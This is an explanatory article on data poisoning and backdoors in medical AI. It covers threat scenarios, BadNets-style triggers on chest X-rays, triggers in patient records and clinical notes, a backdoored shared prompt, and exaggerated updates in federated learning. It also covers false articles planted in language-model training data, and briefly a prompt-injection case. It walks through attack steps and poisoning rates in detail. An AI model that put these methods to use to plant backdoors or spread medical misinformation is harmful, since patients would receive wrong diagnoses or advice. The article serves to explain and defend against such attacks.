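# Data poisoning of medical AI models, and how to test a downloaded model for tampering

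## Clinical models, their suppliers and the ways they can be altered

Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the resulting model behaves as an attacker wants. A medical model may read scans, estimate a patient's risk or draft clinical text. The attacker may want it to make errors on chosen patients while working normally for everyone else. An attacker with access to the finished model can try to get the same effect by editing it directly.

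Hospitals rarely build an entire model themselves. Some buy a finished product, often from their electronic record supplier, and others download a published model and adapt it. In 2024, 31.5% of 2,174 surveyed US hospitals had generative AI in their record system, and another 24.7% planned to add it within a year, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*.

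### What a clinical model consists of

A clinical prediction model takes information about a patient and returns an estimate. It has an input, a set of weights and an output, and the hospital usually adds a decision threshold. A deterioration score, which warns that a patient on a ward is getting worse, shows the parts most simply. The input is a list of numbers from the record: heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure, recent blood tests. In the plainest design the model multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

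p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The x's are the patient's measurements. The w's are the weights, the numbers that are set in training and that a user downloads. The output p might be the probability that the patient will need intensive care within a day. If the hospital sets the alert threshold at 0.2, a patient who scores 0.25 sets off an alert. An attacker can silence that alert by lowering the score only to 0.19.

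A chest X-ray classifier has the same parts on a larger scale. Its input is a grid of pixel values, it typically has millions of weights, and its output is a score for each finding, such as pneumonia or a suspicious nodule. Nobody can tell what an individual weight is for by looking at it, which is a large part of why tampering is hard to see. UCLH (2026), a London hospital trust, described a trial of such a model alongside radiologists. When the model flagged an X-ray and the radiologist did not, patients waited a median of 106 days for a cancer diagnosis, significantly longer than when the two agreed. If someone had altered the model so that it did not flag those X-rays, its results would have matched the radiologists' and nobody would have had a reason to look again.

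A medical language model takes text and returns a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. Software picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process until the note or answer is complete. The output has no clinical threshold unless the hospital creates one, for example by having the model sort patients' messages into urgent and routine. Without a threshold, the safeguard is the clinician who reads the draft.

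All three kinds of model get their weights in much the same way. A developer assembles n examples, each a pair of an input xᵢ and a correct answer yᵢ, and a training program adjusts the weights w to make the average error small:

minimise (1/n) Σ L(f_w(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f_w(xᵢ) is the model's output and L measures how far it is from yᵢ. The formula treats legitimate training pairs and those planted by an attacker the same way, so both affect the weights.

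### From data collection to the ward

To train the X-ray classifier, hospitals export images from their archives, and radiologists or software label each one. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) lists radiology technicians, pathology staff, documentation staff, data analysts and research coordinators as people who could slip in poisoned examples during ordinary work. Even more people could poison a language model, because developers gather much of its training text from the web. NYU Langone, a New York academic hospital system, describes attacks in which outsiders place false text online in time for a known web crawl. A hospital can inspect the examples it contributed but seldom anyone else's, partly because of privacy law.

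The developer then trains the model. The developer's engineers, contractors and anyone who has broken into its systems could change the data, the training program or the weights. From this point the hospital depends on the developer's description of where the data came from, how many patients they cover and how accurate the model was on a test set. Some consortia use federated learning to avoid pooling patient data. Each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own patients' data and sends only the changes in the weights to a central server, which combines them. A dishonest participant can send doctored changes, and the other hospitals cannot inspect the data that produced them.

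Many developers start from a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data for others to adapt. They fine-tune it, which means they continue its training on a smaller dataset for a particular task. A hospital can fine-tune a model itself, in which case it knows exactly what is in the fine-tuning data but very little about the earlier data. Flaws in the original model may remain after fine-tuning. According to IARPA's *TrojAI*, a summary of a US intelligence research programme on hidden tampering, a malicious rule in a published model could persist after the model is modified for a new use.

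Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. The developer uploads the weights file to a public repository, where the account holder, or a thief with the account's password, could replace it. Anyone could also upload an altered copy under a similar name. A hospital that downloads the model has white-box access, meaning it can read every weight and watch the model's internal activity. The weights do not come with provenance, the record of where the data and the model came from and who changed them, unless the developer supplies it separately. A hospital that rents a model as an online service typically has only black-box access, meaning it can send inputs and read outputs.

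On the ward, other software feeds records or images into the model and shows the result to staff. The people who maintain that software could replace the model's weights or change its threshold. The hospital can see more at this stage than at any earlier one, because it can log every input and output and later compare them with patient outcomes. The supplier may then retrain the model on new hospital records and ship an update, which repeats the whole sequence.

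Building a model in-house shortens the supply chain but does not eliminate it. Abtahi and colleagues point out that insiders can poison an internal model just as effectively, and that such models still depend on outside foundation models, open-source software and cloud services.

### Three aims of poisoning

General degradation makes the model worse for everybody. For example, an attacker could mislabel a large number of X-rays to make a classifier trained on them unreliable. An ordinary accuracy test has a good chance of exposing this fairly crude sabotage.

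A targeted error affects only one patient group. For example, a classifier might miss pneumonia in women over 70 but read every other image correctly. If the group is small, overall accuracy hardly changes. These errors also resemble the disparities that medical models can learn from data that has not been tampered with, and Abtahi and colleagues expect this resemblance to delay suspicion of sabotage.

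A backdoor, also called a Trojan, is a hidden rule in a model that produces a chosen error when a trigger is present. The trigger is a feature of the input, such as a mark, a phrase, a value or a topic. A backdoored image classifier gives the right answer on an image without the trigger and the attacker's answer on the same image with the trigger added. IARPA explains that the trigger must be rare in normal use, or the errors would make users suspicious. The trigger can also be something that already exists in the world, as in IARPA's example of a classifier that mistakes anyone with a military patch for a civilian. The medical counterpart would be a feature that some patients already have, such as an implant visible on an X-ray. A backdoor with that kind of trigger differs little from a targeted error on a group of patients.

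Three measurements recur in the research on backdoors:

- Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs without the trigger.
- The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. If 100 X-rays with pneumonia carry the trigger and the model calls 95 of them clear, the rate is 95%.
- The poisoning rate is the share of the training examples that the attacker has poisoned. In one hypothetical case from Abtahi and colleagues, 250 poisoned images sit among a million, a rate of 0.025%.

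An attacker who edits a model's weights directly may not need any poisoned examples, in which case searching the training data will not reveal the tampering.

### Attacks that leave the weights alone

Several other attacks on clinical AI are easy to confuse with poisoning. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* lists adversarial inputs, data poisoning, prompt manipulation and compromised retrieval sources as separate risks.

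With an adversarial input, the attacker alters a particular image, often too slightly for a person to notice, to exploit a weakness that an honestly trained model already has. To hospital staff this can look the same as a backdoor, because in both cases the model gets an altered image wrong. But a backdoor is a weakness the attacker added, so an untampered copy of the model would normally read the backdoor attacker's image correctly. An adversarial image is designed to fool the untampered copy.

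In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read, such as a referral letter or a web page, and the model follows them. HiddenLayer (2026), a security company, reported this vulnerability in an AI assistant that documented visits for more than two million patients a week. One of its researchers watched a physician use the assistant in autumn 2025, and within two hours of examining the product the company's team had found a chain of flaws that included hidden prompt injection. The case did not involve poisoning. An attacker can also corrupt the documents that a model looks up before it answers, which the review calls compromised retrieval sources.

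In all these cases, the model works normally again once someone removes the bad input, whereas poisoned weights stay poisoned in every copy that hospitals have installed. Because these attacks leave the weights unchanged, a clean weights file offers no protection against a malicious referral letter.

### The threat analysis by Abtahi and colleagues

Abtahi and colleagues, mainly at the Karolinska Institutet in Stockholm, have made the most detailed attempt to apply poisoning research to hospitals. They selected 41 security and medical AI studies from 2019 to 2025 and used them to construct eight hypothetical attack scenarios.

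| Hypothetical scenario | Attacker | Projected time to detection | Authors' confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia detector misses cases in chosen demographic groups | Insider with access to the image archive | 6–12 months | Medium |
| Clinical language model favours certain medications | Insider with access to training feedback | 6–12 months | Medium |
| Operating-room scheduler favours certain providers | Insider with system access | 3–6 months | Medium |
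| Pathology model, shared through federated learning, misreads rare cancers | One compromised institution | Over 1 year | Medium |
| Fake patients with scripted histories contaminate health records | Coordinated group | Over 1 year, or never | Low |
| Organ allocation favours certain centres or groups | Insider at the allocation network | 3–5 years | Low |
| Crisis triage puts certain groups last | Insider with access to past triage records | Over 1 year | Low |
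| Vendor's foundation model carries a backdoor into 50–200 institutions | State-backed group, vendor insider or competitor | Over 1 year | Medium |

The basic attacker in this analysis can add training examples through a legitimate job and knows roughly what type of model the hospital uses, but has no access to the model's code, the training systems or the deployed software. The suggested motives include harm to particular patients, sabotage of an institution, commercial advantage, ideology and personal gain. AuntMinnieEurope's *When your AI reads the ransom note* adds extortion. In it, Renato Cuocolo of the University of Salerno imagines a criminal who corrupts a small share of a hospital's data and then sells a list of which data are still correct. Some scenarios require an attacker with more access or resources. In the compromised-vendor scenario, the attacker controls the training process.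 The fake-patient scenario requires recruiting 200 to 500 people over 12 to 18 months, at an estimated cost of $20,000 to $200,000.

None of the eight scenarios has a "high" confidence rating, which would require direct support from studies relevant to health care. Five are rated "medium", meaning that analogous studies in related fields support them, and three are rated "low", meaning that they are extrapolations with significant uncertainty. The vendor scenario, which the paper describes as the most dangerous, is based on research into backdoors that survive further training and on the SolarWinds case, in which intruders altered a software company's product and so reached thousands of its customers. SolarWinds sold network software, not AI. Much of the laboratory evidence for the other scenarios also comes from outside medicine, from general models on standard image and text collections,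 although some medical imaging data is included.

The detection delays are even less certain. They come from expert judgement and vary within the paper: 6 to 12 months in the abstract, 6 to 24 months in the results, and "often 12-24+ months" in the conclusions. Firmer estimates would be hard to make without an incident to measure. The analysis is best read as a list of places where access exists, since it does not estimate how likely anyone is to use that access.

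### The record of real incidents

As of December 2026, there appears to be no publicly documented case of anyone deliberately poisoning a clinical model that a hospital was using, though an incident database could hold one that has not reached the news or the medical literature. In Karolinska Institutet's *AI's promise in health care comes with a hidden vulnerability* (2026), an interviewer asked Farhad Abtahi whether such attacks were happening in health care, and he answered that he was not suggesting so. The absence of documented cases is only moderately reassuring, because a well-made backdoor leaves normal performance intact and a hospital would probably attribute a few missed pneumonias to ordinary error.

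AI Security Wire's *Incident Report*, on an anonymous website, describes a 2026 attack on the X-ray AI of an NHS trust in the east of England. The attack is unconfirmed, and neither the health service nor a regulator appears to have issued a statement supporting the claim. Even if the report is accurate, it is not an example of model tampering, because it describes an attack that altered the images and left the model untouched.

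A deliberate experiment on general chatbots came closer to poisoning. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* describes how Almira Osmanovic Thunström of the University of Gothenburg and her team invented an eye condition, "bixonimania", in early 2024. They spread it through two blog posts and two preprints, at least one of which stated that the whole paper was made up. By April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini were describing the disease as real, and ChatGPT was telling users whether their symptoms matched it. This would be poisoning only if the false text had entered the models' training data, and the chatbots may instead have found it by searching the web as they answered.

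The nearest real precedent in clinical software is the case of Practice Fusion, a San Francisco supplier of electronic health records, though no machine learning has been reported in it. In January 2020 the company agreed to pay $145 million to settle criminal and civil investigations. According to the US Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, it admitted taking kickbacks from a major opioid manufacturer in exchange for using its software to influence prescribing. It had asked for nearly $1 million to create an alert that would lead doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids, and the manufacturer's marketing department paid for the alert and helped to design it. Prosecutors alleged thirteen similar arrangements with drug companies. Between 2014 and 2019, clinicians wrote numerous prescriptions after seeing alerts that drug companies had helped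 to design, and they had little way of knowing about the companies' influence. The agreement with prosecutors required Practice Fusion to have an independent body approve any sponsored alert before it went live.

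## How poisoned scans and patient records plant a backdoor

An attacker who can edit training examples does not need access to the training program or the weights, because ordinary training turns the edited examples into a backdoor. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, described the construction that most later attacks copy or modify. They used general image models, but the steps would be the same for a chest X-ray classifier:

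1. The attacker chooses a trigger, such as a small white square in one corner, and a target answer, such as "normal".
2. The attacker adds the square to a small share of the training images that show pneumonia and changes their labels to "normal".
3. The developer trains the model as usual on the mixture of poisoned and ordinary images.
4. Once the model is in use, the attacker adds the square to a chosen patient's X-ray, and the model calls it normal.

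Gu and colleagues first tried this on handwritten digits, where a single bright pixel in the corner was enough to trigger the backdoor. They trained a separate model for each of the 90 ways to mistake one digit for another. No model's error rate on ordinary images was more than 0.17 percentage points above that of an untampered model. Every model gave the attacker's chosen answer for at least 99.9% of the images that contained the trigger.

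The researchers then poisoned a detector of US traffic signs, using a yellow square the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The detector labelled 90.3% of stop signs with the trigger as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on ordinary signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for the untampered version. The trigger also worked on a real stop sign near the researchers' office. They stuck a Post-it note on the sign and photographed it, and the detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

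### Why the network learns both rules

Hanif, Shamshad and colleagues (2024), in *BAPLe*, a paper on medical image models, write the attacker's training objective as a sum of two parts. Slightly simplified, it is:

minimise λ_c Σ_clean L(f_w(x), y) + λ_p Σ_poisoned L(f_w(B(x)), t)

The first part is the usual loss on clean examples. In the second part, B(x) is an example with the trigger added and t is the attacker's chosen answer. The factors λ_c and λ_p set how much each part counts, and an attacker who runs the training can choose them. If the attacker only supplies data, both factors are 1 and the sum is the ordinary loss over the mixed dataset, so the attacker can strengthen the second part only by adding more poisoned examples.

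A single set of weights can make both parts small because they hardly conflict. Suppose the deterioration score's weighted sum s has one more input, x_t, with weight w_t, and x_t is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. For a patient without the trigger, w_t × x_t is always 0, so training can change w_t without affecting the prediction. A very ill patient with s = 2 and no trigger gets a risk of 0.88. If training on poisoned examples has pushed w_t to −6, the same patient with the trigger gets s = −4 and a risk of 0.02, far below an alert threshold of 0.2.

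No single input to an image network represents the trigger, so the network has to learn to detect it from pixels. Gu and colleagues found three groups of units late in their traffic-sign detector that were active only when the trigger was in the picture. The trigger did not affect the other units. It is easy to learn because it looks much the same every time and always goes with the same answer, whereas pneumonia looks different from one patient to the next.

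Even simple models pick up the extra rule. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, poisoned between 5% and 20% of the training images in two general collections, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing. They trained logistic regression, which works like the deterioration score, and two other standard methods that predate deep learning. Attack success ranged from 96.7% to 100%, and clean accuracy fell by at most 3.3 percentage points. When they instead gave 20% of the images random wrong labels with no trigger, logistic regression lost 7 points on the digits. Random wrong labels contradict the correct labels on similar images, so the model learns a compromise that is less accurate overall. A trigger makes the poisoned images visibly different from the rest, so the model can learn the extra rule without that compromise.

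### A worked example on small chest X-rays

Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, applied the BadNets construction to a medical model, mainly to test ways of finding the poisoned images afterwards. The training data were 4,708 chest X-rays from PneumoniaMNIST, a public set of images shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels. Tamang painted a solid white 3-by-3-pixel square near the bottom right corner of some pneumonia images and relabelled them as normal. Tamang then trained a small neural network five times at each poisoning rate, each time from a different random starting point.

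| Poisoning rate | Poisoned images | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 2.9% | 86.6% |
| 1% | about 47 | 98.9% | 86.9% |
| 5% | 235 | 99.9% | 86.2% |
| 10% | 471 | 100% | 75.6% |

The 2.9% in the first row comes from untampered models, which misread a few pneumonia images even without a backdoor. About 47 poisoned images raised that figure to 98.9%. Clean accuracy was slightly higher at 1% poisoning than with no poisoning, but this is noise, since the untampered models differed from one another by about 3 points.

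At 10% poisoning, average clean accuracy fell by 11 points. Most of the fall came from a single run that reached only 46.8%, which is worse than calling every image pneumonia. Tamang did not establish the cause, though the training may have failed to converge. The attack success rate in that run is weak evidence of a backdoor, because a broken model that tended to answer "normal" would also score well. The other four runs averaged 82.8%, still a little below the untampered models. Heavy poisoning may have caused this smaller drop, since 28% of the training images labelled normal at this rate were triggered pneumonia images. Poisoning 1% of the data works almost as well, so an attacker would have no reason to poison 10%.

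The images were tiny, which limits how far the results apply to hospitals. A 3-by-3-pixel square covers just over 1% of a 28-by-28 image. The same share of an X-ray 2,000 pixels wide would be a white block more than 200 pixels wide, which a radiologist would notice at once. Shrinking an X-ray this far also removes small nodules and fine texture, leaving the network less genuine detail to learn from. Forty-seven images might not be enough to put an inconspicuous backdoor into a full-size clinical model.

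### Triggers and labels that are harder to notice

A white square and a wrong label both give an inspector something to find. Other attacks remove one or both.

The attacker can avoid wrong labels by adding the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class, such as X-rays of healthy lungs. A radiologist who rechecks the labels will agree with all of them, but the model still learns to associate the trigger with the answer "normal". This association is usually weaker because the network can already predict the label from the healthy lungs. Attackers generally compensate by poisoning more images or by distorting them so that their genuine features are harder to use. The method also works on text. Lyu (2025), in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, tested it on BERT, a general language model trained here to judge whether a text is positive or negative.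 With an extra term in the training loss, several attacks succeeded nearly 100% of the time, whether the labels were changed or correct. To add that term, an attacker must control the training program as well as the data.

The attacker can also make the trigger too faint to see. A Fourier transform breaks an image down into wave-like patterns of light and dark, from broad gradients to fine texture. Each pattern has an amplitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which is its position. The phases carry most of the recognisable structure. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *FIBA*, took an unrelated photograph and blended the amplitudes of its broadest patterns into medical images, leaving the phases alone. The poisoned scan looks like the original with very slightly different shading. They tested this trigger on three medical tasks:

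| Task | Effect of the trigger | Poisoning rate | Clean score, untampered and poisoned | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying skin lesions (25,331 images) | Any lesion becomes actinic keratosis, a precancerous patch | 10% | 86.2% and 85.4% accuracy | 99.5% of images |
| Outlining kidney tumours (210 CT cases) | Tumour becomes healthy kidney | 30% | 56.2% and 54.5% overlap with the true tumour | 71.4% of tumour pixels |
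| Finding image flaws in endoscopy (2,147 frames) | A flaw becomes an instrument | 20% | 19.4 and 19.5 out of 100 for detecting flaws | 16.6% of flaws |

On the skin images, the faint trigger was no more effective than a plain white square, which succeeded 99.9% of the time. On the kidney scans, the square succeeded only 59.0% of the time. Feng and colleagues attribute the difference to the visible mark damaging the pixels it covers, which matters when a model has to give an answer for every pixel. They poisoned a far larger share of the data than a technician could slip in unnoticed. That amount fits better with another route they mention, in which a hospital hands its patient data to an outside company for training.

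Faint triggers can also be imprecise. Blending in other photographs initially set off the skin-lesion backdoor on 83% of images. Feng and colleagues cut this to 7% by adding training images that had other photographs blended in but kept their correct labels.

A third option is a trigger that already occurs in clinics and so would not look odd. X-rays routinely show side markers, hospital logos, monitoring leads and pacemakers. An attacker could relabel existing images that contain such an object, without editing any pixels in training or when the model is in use. However, the training data will also contain correctly labelled images with the same object, which weaken the backdoor. Other patients' scans can contain the object too, and misreading them could reveal the attack. The Post-it experiment shows that an everyday object can work as a trigger, but it used a general model and an object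 that ordinary photographs of stop signs do not contain.

### Patient records and clinical notes

Triggers are harder to put in health records than in images because many changes would be absurd, such as a patient's height varying from hour to hour. In *Machine Learning with Electronic Health Records is vulnerable to Backdoor Trigger Attacks*, Joe, Mehra and colleagues (2021) dealt with this problem in what they believed was the first backdoor attack on such records. They used MIMIC-III, a public collection of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital, to train models that predict whether a patient will die in the hospital. The data covered 21,139 patients, with 17 measurements for each of the first 48 hours.

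Their trigger was a fixed set of small shifts in those measurements. They based the shifts on how each measurement normally varies over time, so blood pressure could change a lot and height hardly at all. They poisoned 1% to 5% of the training records, and with less than 5% poisoned, the attack success rate averaged 97% across three types of model. Performance on clean records stayed about the same. The attack could change a model's prediction from survival to death, or the reverse.

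A year later, Joe, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models*, found a more efficient trigger that uses missing values. More than half the cells in these records are empty because staff do not measure everything every hour. Developers fill the empty cells with estimates and often give the model a second grid that marks each cell as measured or estimated, which improves its accuracy. The trigger was a particular pattern in that second grid. On the simplest of four models, the attack had a 98% success rate with 0.4% of the training records poisoned, whereas the attack that shifted measurements had needed 3%.

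Clean performance fell by an average of only 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The drop was larger when the models were trained to miss deaths at a 5% poisoning rate. Only 13.5% of the training patients had died, so relabelling 5% of records as survivors left too few deaths to learn from. The attack also works only if the model uses the grid of gaps. To trigger it for a real patient, an attacker would have to control which of 816 cells were filled, which probably means tampering with the record software.

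In a 2022 study, Joe and colleagues also aimed the backdoor at one group, patients weighing more than 80 kg. They first added the trigger to the heavier patients' records and changed the labels, but the backdoor affected lighter patients as well. They then added the trigger to some lighter patients' records and left those labels correct, which taught the models to ignore it in that group. Most of the models then did worse than random guessing on heavier patients with the trigger, and the effect on lighter patients was much smaller. Relabelling the group's records without a trigger would be simpler but easier to detect, because the errors would appear in any test that measured the group's accuracy separately.

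In free text, the trigger can be a short string of letters. In *BadCLM*, Lyu, Bi and colleagues (2024) attacked four language models that predict death in hospital from MIMIC-III clinical notes. The models were trained on 14,068 hospital visits. The researchers inserted strings such as "mn" or "cf" into some notes and changed the outcome labels of those notes. They also added a term to the training loss that made part of each model concentrate on the trigger, so the attack requires control of the training as well as the data.

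The attack succeeded 88% to 91% of the time on the four models, though Lyu and colleagues give no poisoning rate with these results. They measured clean performance by AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. Three of the models scored within 0.01 of their untampered versions, and the fourth rose from 0.83 to 0.86. On one model, they tested changing deaths to survivals and survivals to deaths, and both succeeded 90% of the time. In practice, an attacker would need to choose the string with some care, because "CF" is a common abbreviation for cystic fibrosis and genuine notes might trigger a backdoor that used it.

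### A backdoor in a shared prompt

The attacks described so far all change the model's weights, but Hanif and colleagues found a way to plant a backdoor in a medical foundation model without changing them.

The attacked models pair two networks, one that turns an image into a list of numbers and one that does the same for text. To classify a tissue sample, software writes a sentence for each possible answer, such as "a histopathology image of tumour", and picks the sentence whose numbers best match the image's. Prompt learning makes this more accurate with little extra training. It replaces the opening words of each sentence with a short set of adjustable numbers, called the learned prompt, and trains only those numbers, using a few labelled images. A hospital might send some images to a service provider and receive a prompt in return, or download a prompt that someone has shared.

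In BAPLe, the attacker is the provider, who minimises the two-part loss by adjusting only the prompt and the trigger and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The trigger combines noise too faint to see with a small patch, which can look like a logo or another mark common on medical images. Because the hospital's copy of the model is identical to the published one, checking the weights file would not reveal any tampering.

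Hanif and colleagues tested a backdoor attack on four medical models, using six sets of chest X-rays and tissue images. In one experiment they poisoned 8 of 288 images of colon tissue. The attack succeeded on 99.9% of images containing the trigger. Accuracy on images without the trigger was 91.3%, compared with 90.8% for an unpoisoned prompt. Hanif and colleagues report this as a 5% poisoning rate, although 8 in 288 is 2.8%. At a stated rate of 1%, success fell to 58.6%. Tamang's attack was far more successful at the same rate, but it used 47 poisoned images rather than about three. With very small training sets, the number of poisoned images is more informative than the rate.

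The backdoor sometimes reduced accuracy on clean images. For the model MedCLIP on one set of chest X-rays, clean accuracy fell from 58.5% to 47.2%, a loss that a hospital could notice by testing the model on its own images. The specially trained trigger was not always necessary either. On COVID-19 X-rays, a plain patch succeeded 51.0% of the time with MedCLIP, compared with 99.4% for BAPLe. With another model, BioMedCLIP, the plain patch succeeded 97.5% of the time.

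Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) tested in *BAPLe++* whether a poisoned prompt still works when a hospital uses it with a different model from the one it was made for. They copied the prompt and trigger unchanged and compared the result with an attack built for the second model. On chest X-rays, prompts made for MedCLIP lost less than 10 percentage points of attack success on BioMedCLIP, but prompts made for BioMedCLIP lost much more on MedCLIP. Between PLIP and QuiltNet, two models for tissue images, transfer was about equally strong in both directions and depended on the dataset. It was strongest on a set of digestive-tract images, where attack success barely fell. But accuracy on clean images dropped substantially there, so a hospital that tried the prompt before using it would have had a warning.

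Some of this transfer may come from the noise itself rather than the prompt. The attacker tunes the noise against the frozen image network, so it may act partly as an adversarial input that misleads even a model with a clean prompt. If so, replacing the prompt, as Khan and colleagues do in a repair method called DePLe, would remove only part of the problem.

### One hospital among many

Federated learning gives every participating hospital a way in. In each round, hospital i returns a change Δᵢ to the current weights w, and the server averages the changes from all N hospitals:

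w_new = w + (1/N)(Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_N)

A dishonest hospital can poison its own records and then train as instructed. If ten hospitals have the same number of patients and one poisons a tenth of its data, 1% of all the data is poisoned. That rate was enough in Tamang's experiment, but Tamang trained on all the data in one place, and averaging with nine honest hospitals could dilute the effect.

The hospital can overcome the dilution by exaggerating its change. Suppose it wants to raise one weight by 2, and the other nine hospitals send changes close to 0 for that weight. An honest report of 2 would raise the average by only 0.2. If the hospital reports 20 instead, the average is about 2, so the weight changes by the amount it wanted for all ten hospitals. It can do the same for every weight the backdoor needs.

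Robust averaging limits how far one participant can move the result. The server can cap the overall size of each hospital's change, or drop the highest and lowest values for each weight before averaging. It can also use the median, the middle value, instead of the average. In the example, the median of nine values near 0 and one value of 20 is still near 0, so the exaggerated report has almost no effect.

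These rules work best when honest hospitals send similar changes, but a children's hospital or a cancer centre may send unusual changes because its patients are unusual. A server that discards those changes makes the shared model worse for those patients. An attacker can also keep each change within the normal range and build up the backdoor over many rounds. If several hospitals collude, they can shift the median itself. Robust averaging can also conflict with privacy protection. Some systems encrypt the changes so that the server sees only their sum, to stop it from working out details of individual patients, but then the server cannot pick out the hospital that sent 20.

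## How false medical text and altered weights corrupt a language model

The X-ray classifier and the deterioration score learn from labelled examples. A language model learns first from ordinary text, in a stage that developers call pretraining, so an attacker can poison it without touching a label. The developer splits a huge collection of text into tokens, which are words or word fragments, and adjusts the weights to make each token more probable given the ones before it:

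minimise −(1/T) Σ log p_w(token | earlier tokens)

T is the number of tokens. The formula doesn't depend on whether a sentence is true. The developer then fine-tunes the model on a much smaller set of questions and answers and may publish the weights. An attacker can plant false text before pretraining, poison the fine-tuning examples or edit the finished weights.

### False articles in the pretraining data

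*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), by Alber, Yang and colleagues at NYU Langone, is the main medical test of corrupting a model with false training text. The team added false medical articles to The Pile, a public collection of text for training language models, and trained their own models on the altered collection.

They began by sorting The Pile's sources by how easily an outsider could add to them. Most of its medical content comes from PubMed, a library of research papers that the researchers rated as stable, but a significant part comes from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that anyone could have written. They also rated Wikipedia as stable, but noted that a well-timed edit to a little-read article could survive until the next crawl. An attacker can also hide the false text from human visitors. NYU Langone describes fake articles hidden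 in a web page's invisible code, where a crawler might still collect them, such as a fabricated study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia.

The researchers had GPT-3.5-turbo, a commercial chatbot model, write the articles, then mixed them directly into the training data without posting anything online. Writing 50,000 articles, 5,000 for each targeted term, cost less than $100. The topics, 60 in all according to Kowatek's *It's remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, came from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. The researchers left some of them unpoisoned as controls.

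Alber and colleagues first trained seven models with 1.3 billion weights each. One was clean, and the other six had false articles as 0.5% or 1% of their training tokens. They gave each model short openings to continue, such as the name of a disease followed by "treatment" or "risks", and reviewers judged whether hundreds of the resulting passages were harmful. The poisoned models wrote harmful text more often about the targeted topics and, as Kowatek reports, about medical topics that the attack had not targeted. The fake articles were all written in the style of a research paper and recommended something contrary to accepted practice, so the models may have learned that general pattern as well as the particular claims.

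The researchers then looked for the lowest rate of poisoning with vaccine misinformation that still had an effect. In a model with 4 billion weights, trained on 104.7 billion tokens, a rate of 0.001% significantly increased harmful responses. The increase was almost 5%, and the attack took 2,000 articles that cost $5 to generate, according to Kowatek's *Vaccine misinformation can easily poison AI*. The articles averaged 600 tokens each, which fits the poisoning rate, since 0.001% of the training data is about a million tokens. Even a clean model of this kind writes some harmful passages, and the poisoned one wrote only somewhat more.

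This attack has no trigger, so it is not a backdoor. Anyone who asks about vaccines may get a false answer, and the attacker needs no access to patients' records or doctors' questions. The error is also easier to find in principle, because a tester who asks about the right topic will sometimes see it. But the tester does not know which topic to ask about, and the model will still answer correctly some of the time because it was also trained on a great deal of accurate text.

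A poisoning rate measured over the whole dataset can understate the share of false text about a particular drug. Suppose each of 2,000 false articles mentions a drug five times, adding 10,000 mentions. If the drug already appears 200,000 times in the dataset, the false articles supply about 5% of the total mentions. If a rarer drug already appears 10,000 times, they supply half. Specific medications were among the rarest topics that Alber and colleagues counted in The Pile, so an uncommon drug may be an easier target than vaccines.

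### Benchmark results for the poisoned models

Alber and colleagues tested their models on five sets of medical questions: MedQA (1,273 questions from medical licensing exams), MedMCQA (4,183 from entrance exams), PubMedQA (500 about research abstracts) and two medical parts of a general test called MMLU (272 and 265). They also used two general language tests. Because small models tend to choose answers based on their position in the list, the researchers averaged each model's results over every possible order of the choices.

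These benchmarks failed to detect the poisoned models, according to NYU Langone. The benchmarks ask a model to choose among fixed answers, but the reviewers had found the harm in freely written text. Few of the questions are likely to concern a poisoned topic. The models were also so small that they were probably guessing on many exam questions, so poisoning could not lower their scores much.

The researchers poisoned only their own models, not the much larger GPT-4 and LLaMA 2 that NYU Langone's summary names among the targets. Their models also lacked the training in following instructions that developers give chatbots. They did fine-tune one 4-billion-weight model, poisoned at 0.1%, on 16,407 accurate medical questions and answers, but this did not significantly reduce the harmful output. The team also built a screen that checks a model's answers against a database of medical facts.

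### Whether the number or the share of poisoned documents matters

The researchers estimated that a similar attack on the largest language models would cost less than $1,000, Kowatek reports. That figure is consistent with assuming that false articles must make up the same share of the training data. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens uses about 140 times as much text as the 4-billion-weight model did, so the attacker would need nearly 290,000 articles, which would cost about $700. Getting them all into a web crawl would be much harder than generating them.

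Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the assumption can be wrong. They pretrained general language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each poisoned document contained normal text, then a rare trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The aim was to create a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish whenever the phrase appears in its input.

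They put 100, 250 or 500 such documents into the training data and trained 72 models. They counted an attack as successful if perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is, rose by more than 50 after the trigger. Gibberish has very high perplexity. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size.

| Model size (weights) | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share of the tokens | Documents needed to match the smallest model's share |
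|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |

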